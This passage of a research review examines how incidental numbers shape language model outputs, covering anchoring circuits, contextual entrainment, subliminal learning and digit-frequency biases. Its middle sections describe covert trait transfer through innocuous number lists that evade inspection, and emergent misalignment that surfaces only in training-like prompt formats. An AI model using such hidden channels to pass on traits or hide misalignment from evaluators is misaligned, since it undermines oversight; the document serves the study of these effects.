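The circuits of base and instruction-tuned models share almost as many connections (64% to 66%) but are less interchangeable for low anchors. Recovery in the Qwen base model falls from 0.92 to 0.29 with the instruction-tuned model's circuit. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change which connections matter most, so a fix that disables a few connections in a base model might not work after further training.

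The location of the pathway also depends on the model family. In Llama, the important connections start mostly in the earlier layers, which fits Huang and colleagues' result, but in Qwen they start mostly in the middle and later layers. The early effect of anchors therefore does not generalize to all models.

### Dividing the credit among parts of the prompt

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's influence without looking inside the network. He divided each prompt into four fields: a scene such as "The spinner stopped at", a comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. He then ran all 16 combinations of these fields and recorded the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution to an answer, its *Banzhaf value*, is

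contribution = average over the 8 combinations of the other fields of [log P(answer, with the anchor) − log P(answer, without it)]

The main measure compares the average contribution over all 101 answers between high and low anchors. For one question in Gemma-2B, the average contribution was 2.45 higher with the high anchor, equivalent to multiplying the probabilities by about 11.5, and the estimate rose by 29 percentage points. But in GPT-Neo-125M, the estimate rose after the high anchor on all ten versions of the questions, while the average contribution fell on eight.

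This mismatch can arise because the estimate depends only on the answers' relative probabilities. If an anchor doubled the raw probability of all 101 answers, its average contribution would be large, but the estimate would stay the same. An anchor can also raise the estimate while making most answers less likely. The contributions to individual answers are more informative than their average because they could show whether the anchor makes only its own value more likely or also the values around it.

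### Anchoring or copying

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that models tend to repeat what is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, showed that a token becomes a more likely answer just because it has appeared in the context, an effect they call *contextual entrainment*. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probability of such words is usually tiny at first, but it can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

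Entrainment can occur without a repeated sequence, unlike the better-known kind of copying, in which a model sees the start of an earlier sequence again and continues it in the same way. Entrainment depends on a small share of the attention heads. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Turning these off lowered the average rank of the distracting word among possible next tokens from about 38th to about 1,290th, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

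Copying and anchoring should affect nearby values differently. If the slot machine stops on 64 and the model only copies that number, 64 becomes more probable but 67 doesn't. If the model's estimate of Gandhi's age moves towards 64, then 67 and 70 should become more probable too. The average estimate can't distinguish the two, because moving 10 percentage points of probability from 78 to 64 lowers the average by 1.4 years even if no age in between becomes more probable. The quantity m can't either, since it tracks only the correct option and the anchor's option.

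Some results look like copying. In Valencia-Clavijo's experiment, Llama-2-7B's average estimates after high anchors of 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 were mostly within four points of the anchor, although the questions were about different groups of countries. On one question with an anchor of 65, the average was 64.9, and nearly all the probability was on numbers close to 65. Low anchors had no consistent effect of this kind. These prompts also contained a comparison question and stated the anchor twice, which gave the model more reason to repeat it than a slot-machine prompt does. The near-perfect repetition that Bose found for invented commodities also looks like copying, but the model had no other information to use in that case.

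Other results don't fit the simplest version of copying. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model answered with a letter, so making the token "49" more likely would not by itself make "C" more likely. The model has to connect the number in the slot-machine sentence with the same number in the list, which could still be a form of copying but takes an extra step. In Shaki and colleagues' experiment with variables in code, the small and large numbers were 61 apart on average, so copying in 5% of answers would have separated the average estimates by about three. The averages differed by 0.2, in the opposite direction from what copying predicts.

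Restating the number also did not strengthen the effect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, models were told to repeat every number in the prompt before they answered, which put another copy of the anchor closer to the answer. If anchoring happened simply because recent tokens became likelier, it should have increased. Instead it fell slightly in five of the seven models, though the overall drop was not quite statistically significant. The instruction may have had another effect that outweighed that of the extra copy, such as making the models treat the number more explicitly as part of the prompt.

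Copying probably accounts for some of the pull toward the anchor in the slot-machine experiments, since entrainment occurs even with random words and the anchor was always one of the answer options. It is still unclear whether the anchor also shifts the model's estimate. The circuit study can't settle this, because it didn't compare the pathway for numbers with the pathway for a repeated word. The connections it found may be specific to numbers, or they may match anything in the prompt with the list of options.

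### Whether the findings carry over to larger models

The models in these studies are small. Owusu and colleagues looked inside models with 7 or 8 billion weights, as did Huang and colleagues, and Valencia-Clavijo's models had between about 0.1 and 7 billion. Research on entrainment gives some reason to expect larger models to behave differently, but the evidence is mixed on how.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much a word's logit rises after it appears in the context, in models from 111 million to 13 billion weights. For a random word, the rise was 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest, which multiplied the word's odds by about 2.3 and 7. For a false statement about the question itself, such as that Munich is the capital of Germany, the rise shrank from 9.69 to 2.30. True but unrelated statements, which are closest to the slot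 machine, had a slightly larger effect in larger models, with a fitted trend of about 23% more rise for each tenfold increase in size.

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested the effect of whole sentences in the prompt on models with up to 72 billion weights. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat the sentence, but it raised the probability of other sentences on similar topics more than in smaller models. Liu and Chu infer that larger models rely less on repeating tokens and more on meaning. If this applies to numbers, which neither study tested, larger models might copy an anchor less, but the anchor might raise the probability of nearby values more.

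Entrainment can grow stronger without changing more answers. A larger model has usually learned more and puts more probability on its top answer, so a bigger rise in the anchor's logit may still add little to the anchor's probability. This would reconcile the effect of random words, which grows with model size, with the finding that irrelevant numbers change the answers of stronger models less often.

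### An experiment that could separate them

The most direct way to distinguish copying from a shifted estimate is to leave the anchor out of the answer options. With the Gandhi question and its options from 64 to 79, the slot machine could stop on 50 or 90. Copying would make 50 or 90 more likely, but neither is an option. If the model still moved probability towards the younger ages after 50 and the older ones after 90, compared with a matched control, its estimate would have shifted. Neither 50 nor 90 shares a first digit with any option, which matters because some models split numbers into digits. An anchor of 60 could favor 64 and 67 just by making the digit 6 more likely.

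A second version with 50 and 90 added to the list would show how much copying contributes. Experimenters should report the change for every option, since a single average could again hide the difference. They could also write the anchor as "fifty", which keeps its meaning but no longer matches the answer's tokens.

Testing many anchor values would also help. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put a dice total from 2 to 12 before a fixed shoplifting case and found that the total changed the average sentence implied by the AI decision model Jev's answers. With eleven totals, researchers can check whether sentences rise steadily with the number, as anchoring predicts, or whether each total mainly makes the matching sentence more likely.

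Disabling attention heads would connect these tests to the model's internal workings. Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of fact, but Liu and Chu found a shared set, 2% to 4% of all heads, and disabling it cut the repetition of sentences by about half. Researchers could identify such heads using repeated words unrelated to numbers, disable the heads, and rerun the slot-machine questions. If the anchor's own option stopped gaining but 50 and 90 still shifted the estimate, the two effects would have at least partly separate causes. Researchers could run the same test on open models with more than 100 billion weights, which are much larger than those studied so far.

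## What fine-tuning on numbers passes on to a model

So far, this report has covered irrelevant numbers in prompts. Numbers in fine-tuning data might also shift a model's later estimates, so that a model trained on documents full of high numbers would guess higher about unrelated things. No published study appears to have tested this directly. Fine-tuning on numbers might also pass on something unrelated to quantity, and there is good evidence for this. Training a model only on lists of numbers can change which animal it names as its favorite.

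### How a preference passes through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. A *student* model picks up a trait of a *teacher* model, such as a preference for owls, by training on the teacher's output about something else. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

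Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. For each preference, they took these steps:

1. They gave a model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal and think about it all the time. This was the teacher.
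2. They had the teacher continue short lists of numbers, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 each time, until they had 30,000 continuations.
3. They removed every continuation that was not a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They asked this student for its favorite animal, in prompts that never mentioned the one they were testing.

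Fine-tuning on any list of numbers could change a model's answers, so the experiment also included a control student trained on lists from the same model without the special system prompt. In one of the most striking results, which involved a politician instead of an animal, Qwen's control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher prompted to love Trump named him in about 78%.

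Other results were much weaker. After training on lists from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. The training also disrupted the Qwen students' answers more broadly in the animal experiments, where they gave a valid answer only about half the time, compared with about 99% for the control.

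The same data had no comparable effect in a prompt. Cloud and colleagues tried putting the teacher's output in a model's context instead of training the model on it, and they also had language models inspect the data. Neither method revealed the trait, according to Hadley and Gultepe (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's trait transferred to the student when both started as the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. They proved a theorem that helps explain this. It applies most directly to a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

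Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes the shared starting weights by a small amount t. Let J be the table of how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about J t. If the student takes one small training step towards matching those outputs, its weights change by

s = c × Jᵀ J t,

where c is a positive number set by the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

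s · t = c × |J t|².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if J t is zero, not at all. This holds whatever the training prompts are about. If t came from a training step that made "owl" a more likely answer, a small step s will usually make "owl" more likely too, and can't make it less likely.

An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is u, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. The teacher and student both start with u and v at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its u to 1, so its u + v is also 1. The student is then trained only on the teacher's numbers. Because u and v affect the numbers equally, training raises both by the same amount and stops when each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them.

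If the student instead started from a different model, in which the numbers depended on v − u, the same training would raise v to 0.5 and lower u to −0.5. The student would match the teacher's numbers perfectly, but its preference for owls would be lower than before.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the principle with a small "teacher" network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that this network had extra outputs that played no part in learning the task. A "student" network with the same starting weights was trained only to match those extra outputs on meaningless images, such as random noise. The student still acquired some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

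The theorem covers only one small step. Real fine-tuning takes many, and after the first, the student is no longer at the starting point it shared with the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the alignment lasts in the handwritten-digit network and accounts for the transfer there.

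### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that starting from the same weights as the teacher is enough to nudge a student in the teacher's direction, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, their training data or both. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

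| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
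| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer between different models does occur. It is usually small, and the medians cover only the students that beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. In practice, the original finding that a shared starting model makes a large effect much more likely still holds fairly well.

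Transfer can also fail either because the teacher's lists lack a signal or because the student is poor at learning from it. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia saved at different points in its initial training. One early version passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to a student from the same point, so its lists contained a signal that the early student learned poorly.

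### How the training method and prompt affect transfer

Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million values. LoRA at *rank* 8 trains two thin tables with 64,000 values in total and adds their product to the original. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

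Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers contained "wolf". After training, the share was 20.8% at LoRA rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

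The system prompt mattered just as much. They fine-tuned students with one of three system prompts: Qwen's default, which tells the model that it is Qwen; one that tells it that it is ChatGPT; and an empty one. They then tested every student with all three. At rank 32, the shares of answers containing "wolf" were as follows:

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
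|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference is strong only when a named system prompt is the same in training and testing. The 19.9% in the top row probably isn't a weak form of transfer, because the student trained with an empty prompt gives almost the same figure when tested with the ChatGPT prompt. For students with cat and eagle preferences, Nief and colleagues kept most of the effect when they applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. The preference seems to be tied to text that was present throughout training.

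Their title slightly overstates the case, however. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, did also find no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, or when they used a plain training algorithm that doesn't adapt its step size to each weight. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with the plain algorithm while training every weight of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it easier to produce in the models people commonly test.

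### Which numbers carry the preference

One early explanation was that some numbers are directly linked to some animals. Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised that of "087", and they called such pairs *entangled tokens*. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the link can work in reverse, so putting "087" in a prompt makes a model favor owls. The effect comes from an apparently irrelevant number, but it doesn't depend on the number's size.

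These links are easy to mismeasure because models split numbers into tokens differently. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) found the opposite of the expected relationship in two Qwen models when it pooled numbers of different token lengths. The reversal disappeared when it compared numbers of the same token length.

Blank and colleagues recount that the preference still passed when Schrodi and colleagues removed entangled tokens from the training lists, so those tokens aren't its main carrier. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to *divergence tokens*, the few places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. Training on those places alone kept the effect, and leaving them out mostly removed it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a love of owls changed the probability of each token in a list. On average,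 five tokens per list accounted for about 67% of the total change.

Whether the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its lists, which kept every number but destroyed the sequences, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues saw the same in Qwen and Gemma. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing random numbers with those frequencies. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

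The frequencies need not differ in any obvious way. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for pandas with lists from the control. Numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, were common in both. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling the two sets apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

According to Blank and colleagues, the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations in a fairly consistent direction, and the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction from the teacher's lists. Removing this shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing it in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. Adding the direction to a Qwen model that had not been trained on the lists did not make it favor raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and, as this account predicts,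 neither did training on the lists.

Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only partly. The student learned a similar shift when they created the teacher by adding such a direction to its activations, but when they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference without any clear shift. They used Gemma 2B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the choice of models may explain the difference in results.

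They also tested whether the lists reflect meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the starting model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Noise should weaken associations that the model learned from text, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. The link between the animal and the numbers therefore seems to come largely from chance details of the particular model's weights, which would explain why transfer to a different model usually fails.

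The effect extends beyond preferences and numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the student became better at counting letters. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the phenomenon as brittle and finds that its strength varies widely between traits. According to Nature Asia's summary of the original paper, Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they tested simplistic and the mechanism unclear.

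### Number lists from a model told to be evil

Betley, Tan and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on lists of numbers in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their main finding was that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. For a second dataset, they told a model to be evil and asked it to continue lists of numbers, then removed the instruction before fine-tuning another model on the lists. These often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so a person reading them might have noticed something odd.

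The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions formatted like its training prompts, but not to ordinary questions. Nief and colleagues found something similar with system prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports the same tendency for emergent misalignment more generally. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, answers were more evil the closer the test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation (the average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73). A test in an unfamiliar format can therefore miss what a model has learned from its training data.

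### Why this is not anchoring

A higher anchor should lead to a higher estimate, but in subliminal learning the number lists change which animal or politician a model names, and answers such as "panda" and "eagle" have no position on a numerical scale. The student model acquires a tendency to behave in a certain way, and the size of the numbers has no evident role in this.

The shuffling experiments support this. Shuffling doesn't change the numbers' average, so it should have little effect on an influence that depends on their size. Yet it removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. In Pythia, frequencies carried much of the preference, but there too the result was a preference for an animal, not a higher or lower estimate.

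A model could also pass on a disposition that concerns numbers, such as a tendency to overestimate. Researchers could tell a teacher to overestimate everything, have it write lists of random numbers, and check whether a student trained on those lists also overestimates. If it did, the cause would still be subliminal learning, since the lists might contain no higher numbers than an ordinary model's. To show anchoring through training data, an experiment has to vary the size of the numbers and keep the source's disposition the same.

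### A number that resurfaced in other answers

The closest thing to such an experiment, by Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), involved a single number. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, they added absurd statements to the fine-tuning data of PaLM-8B, a Google model. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. The model then also used 79 when completing statements about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have.

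This shows that a number in training text can affect a model's answers about unrelated quantities, even with no number in the prompt. But the 79 was not incidental, since it was part of a startling claim, and all the test prompts were about mammals. The researchers didn't train a second model on a lower number, such as 29 million years, so we can't tell whether that would have led to lower answers. The model also repeated 79 itself, which looks more like copying than a shifted estimate. Such repetition was significantly weaker when the researchers scrambled the words of the absurd text or used a sensible text with the same keywords, and most incidental numbers appear in sensible text.

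A larger study, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, examined this kind of spillover, which it calls *priming*, with 1,320 short texts. Each text contained one of 12 keywords. In one, the feeling of joy is associated with the color vermilion, and a model that had learned this text then suggested vermilion as a color for polluted water, sand and human skin. The study measured the effect as

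priming score = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before).

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100, although the model would still output something else 99% of the time.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more predictable ones caused very little. Three exposures to a text were enough for the pattern to appear, even when they were 20 training batches apart. When the researchers rewrote some of the texts to make the keyword less surprising, the priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, which suggests that surprise is a cause of priming. Surprise predicted priming much less well when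 the texts were in the prompt instead of the training data.

The 12 keywords were colors, places, jobs and foods, so it isn't clear how the one-in-a-thousand threshold would apply to numbers. A random four-digit order number has a probability of about one in 9,000, well below the threshold. But a model that writes one digit at a time gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, well above it. Priming was also much weaker across themes, so learning about vermilion had little effect on questions about countries or jobs. An order number might therefore affect what the model writes in other orders but have almost no effect on its estimate of a pelican's weight.

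### An experiment that would test it directly

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing pairs of models whose training data differ only in the size of the incidental numbers. They would write several thousand ordinary documents, such as repair reports or meeting notes, with a reference number in each. One model would train on a version with numbers from 10 to 99, another on a version with numbers from 1000 to 9999, and a third, as a matched control, on a version with letter codes instead. A simple random-number program should choose the numbers, because numbers from a language model could pass on one of that model's traits.

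These two ranges contain the same mix of first digits, so a habit of starting numbers with a 7 could not produce a difference. But their numbers differ in length, and a model might just learn to write longer numbers. A second version could compare 200 to 399 with 600 to 799, whose numbers have the same length but different first digits. If estimates rose with the larger numbers in both versions, neither habit alone could explain both results.

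After training, every model would estimate the same unrelated quantities, with no numbers in the prompt. The best questions are about real things too obscure for the model to have memorized. Half should be in the format of the training documents and half in an ordinary chat, because much of the research on subliminal learning found effects in only one kind of context. A few questions should call for another reference number. The models' answers to those should differ, and if they don't, the training was too weak for the other results to mean much.

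The log anchoring index can measure the effect. Its denominator is ln(100) because the high numbers are typically about 100 times the low ones. If estimates were 5% higher after the high numbers than after the low ones, the index would be about 0.01, much smaller than the effect of a comparison question.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of answers. A thousand answers from one pair of models all depend on the same two sets of weights, which might differ by chance. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new set of number lists changed their results much more than repeating the training on the same lists, so each pair should have newly drawn numbers as well as a new random seed. If the index had a standard deviation of 0.01 across ten pairs, the 95% interval would extend about 0.007 either side of the average. An average of zero would then rule out a difference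 of more than about 3% in the estimates.

If an effect appeared, a further run could show how it arose. In fine-tuning, a model normally learns to predict every token, including the reference numbers. In the further run, researchers could keep those numbers in the text but not train the model to predict them. If the effect then disappeared, it probably came from practice at writing high or low numbers. If it persisted, having the numbers in the text while the model learned to predict the rest would be enough to shift later estimates.

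## How number frequencies in training text shape the answers

A language model is first trained on trillions of words, a stage called *pretraining*, and later fine-tuned on thousands of examples. Some digits and numbers occur far more often than others in the pretraining text, and a model that is unsure of an answer may give a common one, even when the prompt contains no number. Researchers have found many such preferences, but the evidence that number frequencies cause them is mostly correlational.

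### From frequency to preference

Suppose that, in some context in the training text, a share q₁ of numbers begin with 1, a share q₂ begin with 2, and so on, and that the model gives these digits the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its average penalty in training is

loss = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + q₉ ln p₉),

which is smallest when every p equals the matching q. A model with nothing else to go on should therefore reproduce the frequencies in its training text.

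Those frequencies are often very uneven. According to *Benford's law*, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. The law holds well for quantities that spread over several powers of ten, such as town populations and company accounts. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to 10 takes up 4.6%. The law fails for quantities with a narrow range, such as adult heights in centimeters, which nearly all begin with 1. It also makes later digits much more even. The most common second digit, 0, has a probability of 12.0%, and the least common, 9, has 8.5%.

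Under Benford's law, a first digit of 1 is about 6.6 times as common as a 9. If the prompt favors 9 over 1 by a factor of 1,000, the odds are still about 150 to 1 for 9, and the frequencies make no practical difference. If the prompt favors 9 by a factor of only 3, the model will write 1 about 2.2 times as often as 9. A preference for common digits should therefore show mainly when the model is unsure.

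### Digit frequencies and arithmetic errors

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found early evidence of a link between number frequency and accuracy. They counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J, and gave the model multiplication problems after two worked examples. It solved 36% of the problems, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first factor was in the most common tenth than when it was in the rarest tenth. For addition, which it mostly got right, the gap was 17 points. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may explain only part of the gap. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

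Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, studied the digits that models write in their answers. They first found that digit frequencies in a 22.4-terabyte training collection closely follow Benford's law. They then assembled seven kinds of arithmetic, algebra and sequence problems, with more than 1,000 examples of each. The correct answers contain all ten digits equally often, so a model without a digit preference should write each digit about 10% of the time.

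All six open models that Shao and colleagues tested wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time. The preference was stronger in wrong answers. Across Mistral's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit roughly followed Benford's law. This is slightly odd, because the first mistake can come anywhere in a number, and the law predicts nearly even frequencies for every digit after a number's first. The model may have learned a general preference for small digits in every position.

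The researchers traced the preference mainly to feed-forward blocks in the last layers. To test this, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons (single units within those blocks) that most favored the digit 1, only while the model was generating digits. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. In Mistral-7B's answers to problems about roots, it fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

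Shao and colleagues also argue that the digit preference causes errors, because switching off these neurons corrected some wrong answers. The evidence for this is weaker, since almost any small disturbance to a network will fix some answers and spoil others. Accuracy rose by only about 0.16 percentage points on average and fell in four of the 16 combinations. On the root problems, switching off the neurons corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so it must have spoiled about 5.8%.

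### Favorite "random" numbers

A request for a random number has no correct answer, so it shows a model's preferences directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models assign to each integer when asked for a random one from 1 to N. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models.

Several base models chose almost evenly among the numbers, whereas they would have strong favorites if pretraining frequencies explained these choices. With a range of 1 to 30, the total variation distance from an even choice was 0.06 for the base version of OLMo-2-7B. Instruction tuning made the choice less even in all 15 models. For Gemma-3-4B, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, because the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996.

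Round numbers are especially common in text, yet base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every number were equally likely. Tuned models avoided multiples of 10, almost completely when the range was 1 to 100, and almost never chose the first or last number in the range. The number chosen most often depended on the model. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten models and less likely in five. For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the top choice in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. For 1 to 100, 42 was the most common top choice, but in only 13 combinations.

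These habits partly resemble human ones. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini most often chose 47 and 57 from the range 1 to 100, followed by 42 and 73. It compares this with a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, who favored numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, and rarely chose multiples of 10. Instruction tuning may therefore teach models what people think a random number looks like. Ansari considers this possibility but could not test it because the developers have not published their tuning data.

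Such a preference can depend heavily on a few parts of the network. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40 in 16 new wordings. Switching off one neuron raised the share of answers that were 17 from 2% to 77%, while switching off any one of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. Huang and Liu stress that their experiments don't show how training produced the preference.

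### Round numbers and clustered forecasts

Models favor round numbers when they report their confidence, although they avoid them when choosing numbers at random. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

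Models still favored multiples of five on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five are 20% of the possible ratings but made up 71% to 83% of the answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68%, and up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang suggest that the frequency of number tokens in pretraining text is responsible, but they did not test this. People also round when they state their confidence, so a model could have learned that convention rather than a general tendency to produce common numbers. The convention explanation fits better with the fact that tuned models avoid round numbers when choosing at random.

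Forecasts of dates cluster too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. Most of the predictions fell on a few specific dates. They call this an "anchor-point effect", but their sample question contains no date that could act as an anchor.

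A forecaster who can't tell which advance will come sooner should give much the same date for all of them, so repeating a few dates is not necessarily a mistake. But the dates the models predicted did tend to be too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues also scored a rule that always predicts the average date of the events after a model's training cutoff. The rule beat every model, scoring 0.857 against GPT-5.4's 0.270, where 1 means the exact month. But no forecaster could know that average in advance, and the events after GPT-5.4's cutoff span only about seven months, so any date near the middle would score well. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about why the forecasts cluster.

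A model's habit of giving certain dates can be mistaken for forecasting skill. Llama 3.3 had the best date score of the six models, 0.500, but was the worst at identifying which technical approach would lead to an advance. Its average forecast was July 2025, only about five months later than the average true date. It may have scored well because its usual answers happened to fall near the true dates.

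### What the researchers changed

None of these studies varied the number frequencies in pretraining data, which would be the most direct way to test whether those frequencies shape the answers. Razeghi et al. and Wu et al. observed how existing models answered. Dai and Wang changed the response scale and found that the preference for round numbers persisted, but this doesn't show where the preference comes from.

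Shao and colleagues, like Huang and Liu, showed by intervening in the network that particular neurons affect which numbers a model writes. Shao and colleagues also compared how strongly neurons favor each digit with how often that digit occurs in the training data, and found a correlation of 0.95. But with only ten digits, any two measures that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that proving that the training data causes this preference would require controlled changes during training.

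The comparison in Ansari comes closest to testing the effect of training data, because instruction tuning changes that data. But developers change many things at once when they tune a model, and the base and tuned versions also needed different prompt formats. The results are good evidence that tuning strengthens number preferences, but they can't show which training examples are responsible.

Razeghi and colleagues cite two controlled studies outside arithmetic, from 2020 and 2021, that varied pretraining data and found that frequency helped determine whether a model memorized a fact or a rule for a verb form. Frequency probably has some effect on numerical estimates too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

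### How a habit can look like anchoring

A standing preference for a number doesn't depend on any number in the prompt, but it is easy to confuse with anchoring because both are clearest when the model is unsure. For example, the tuned Gemma-3-4B almost always answers 17 when asked for a random number from 1 to 30. If a slot machine stopped on 17 before someone asked the question, the model would appear to have copied its answer from the machine.

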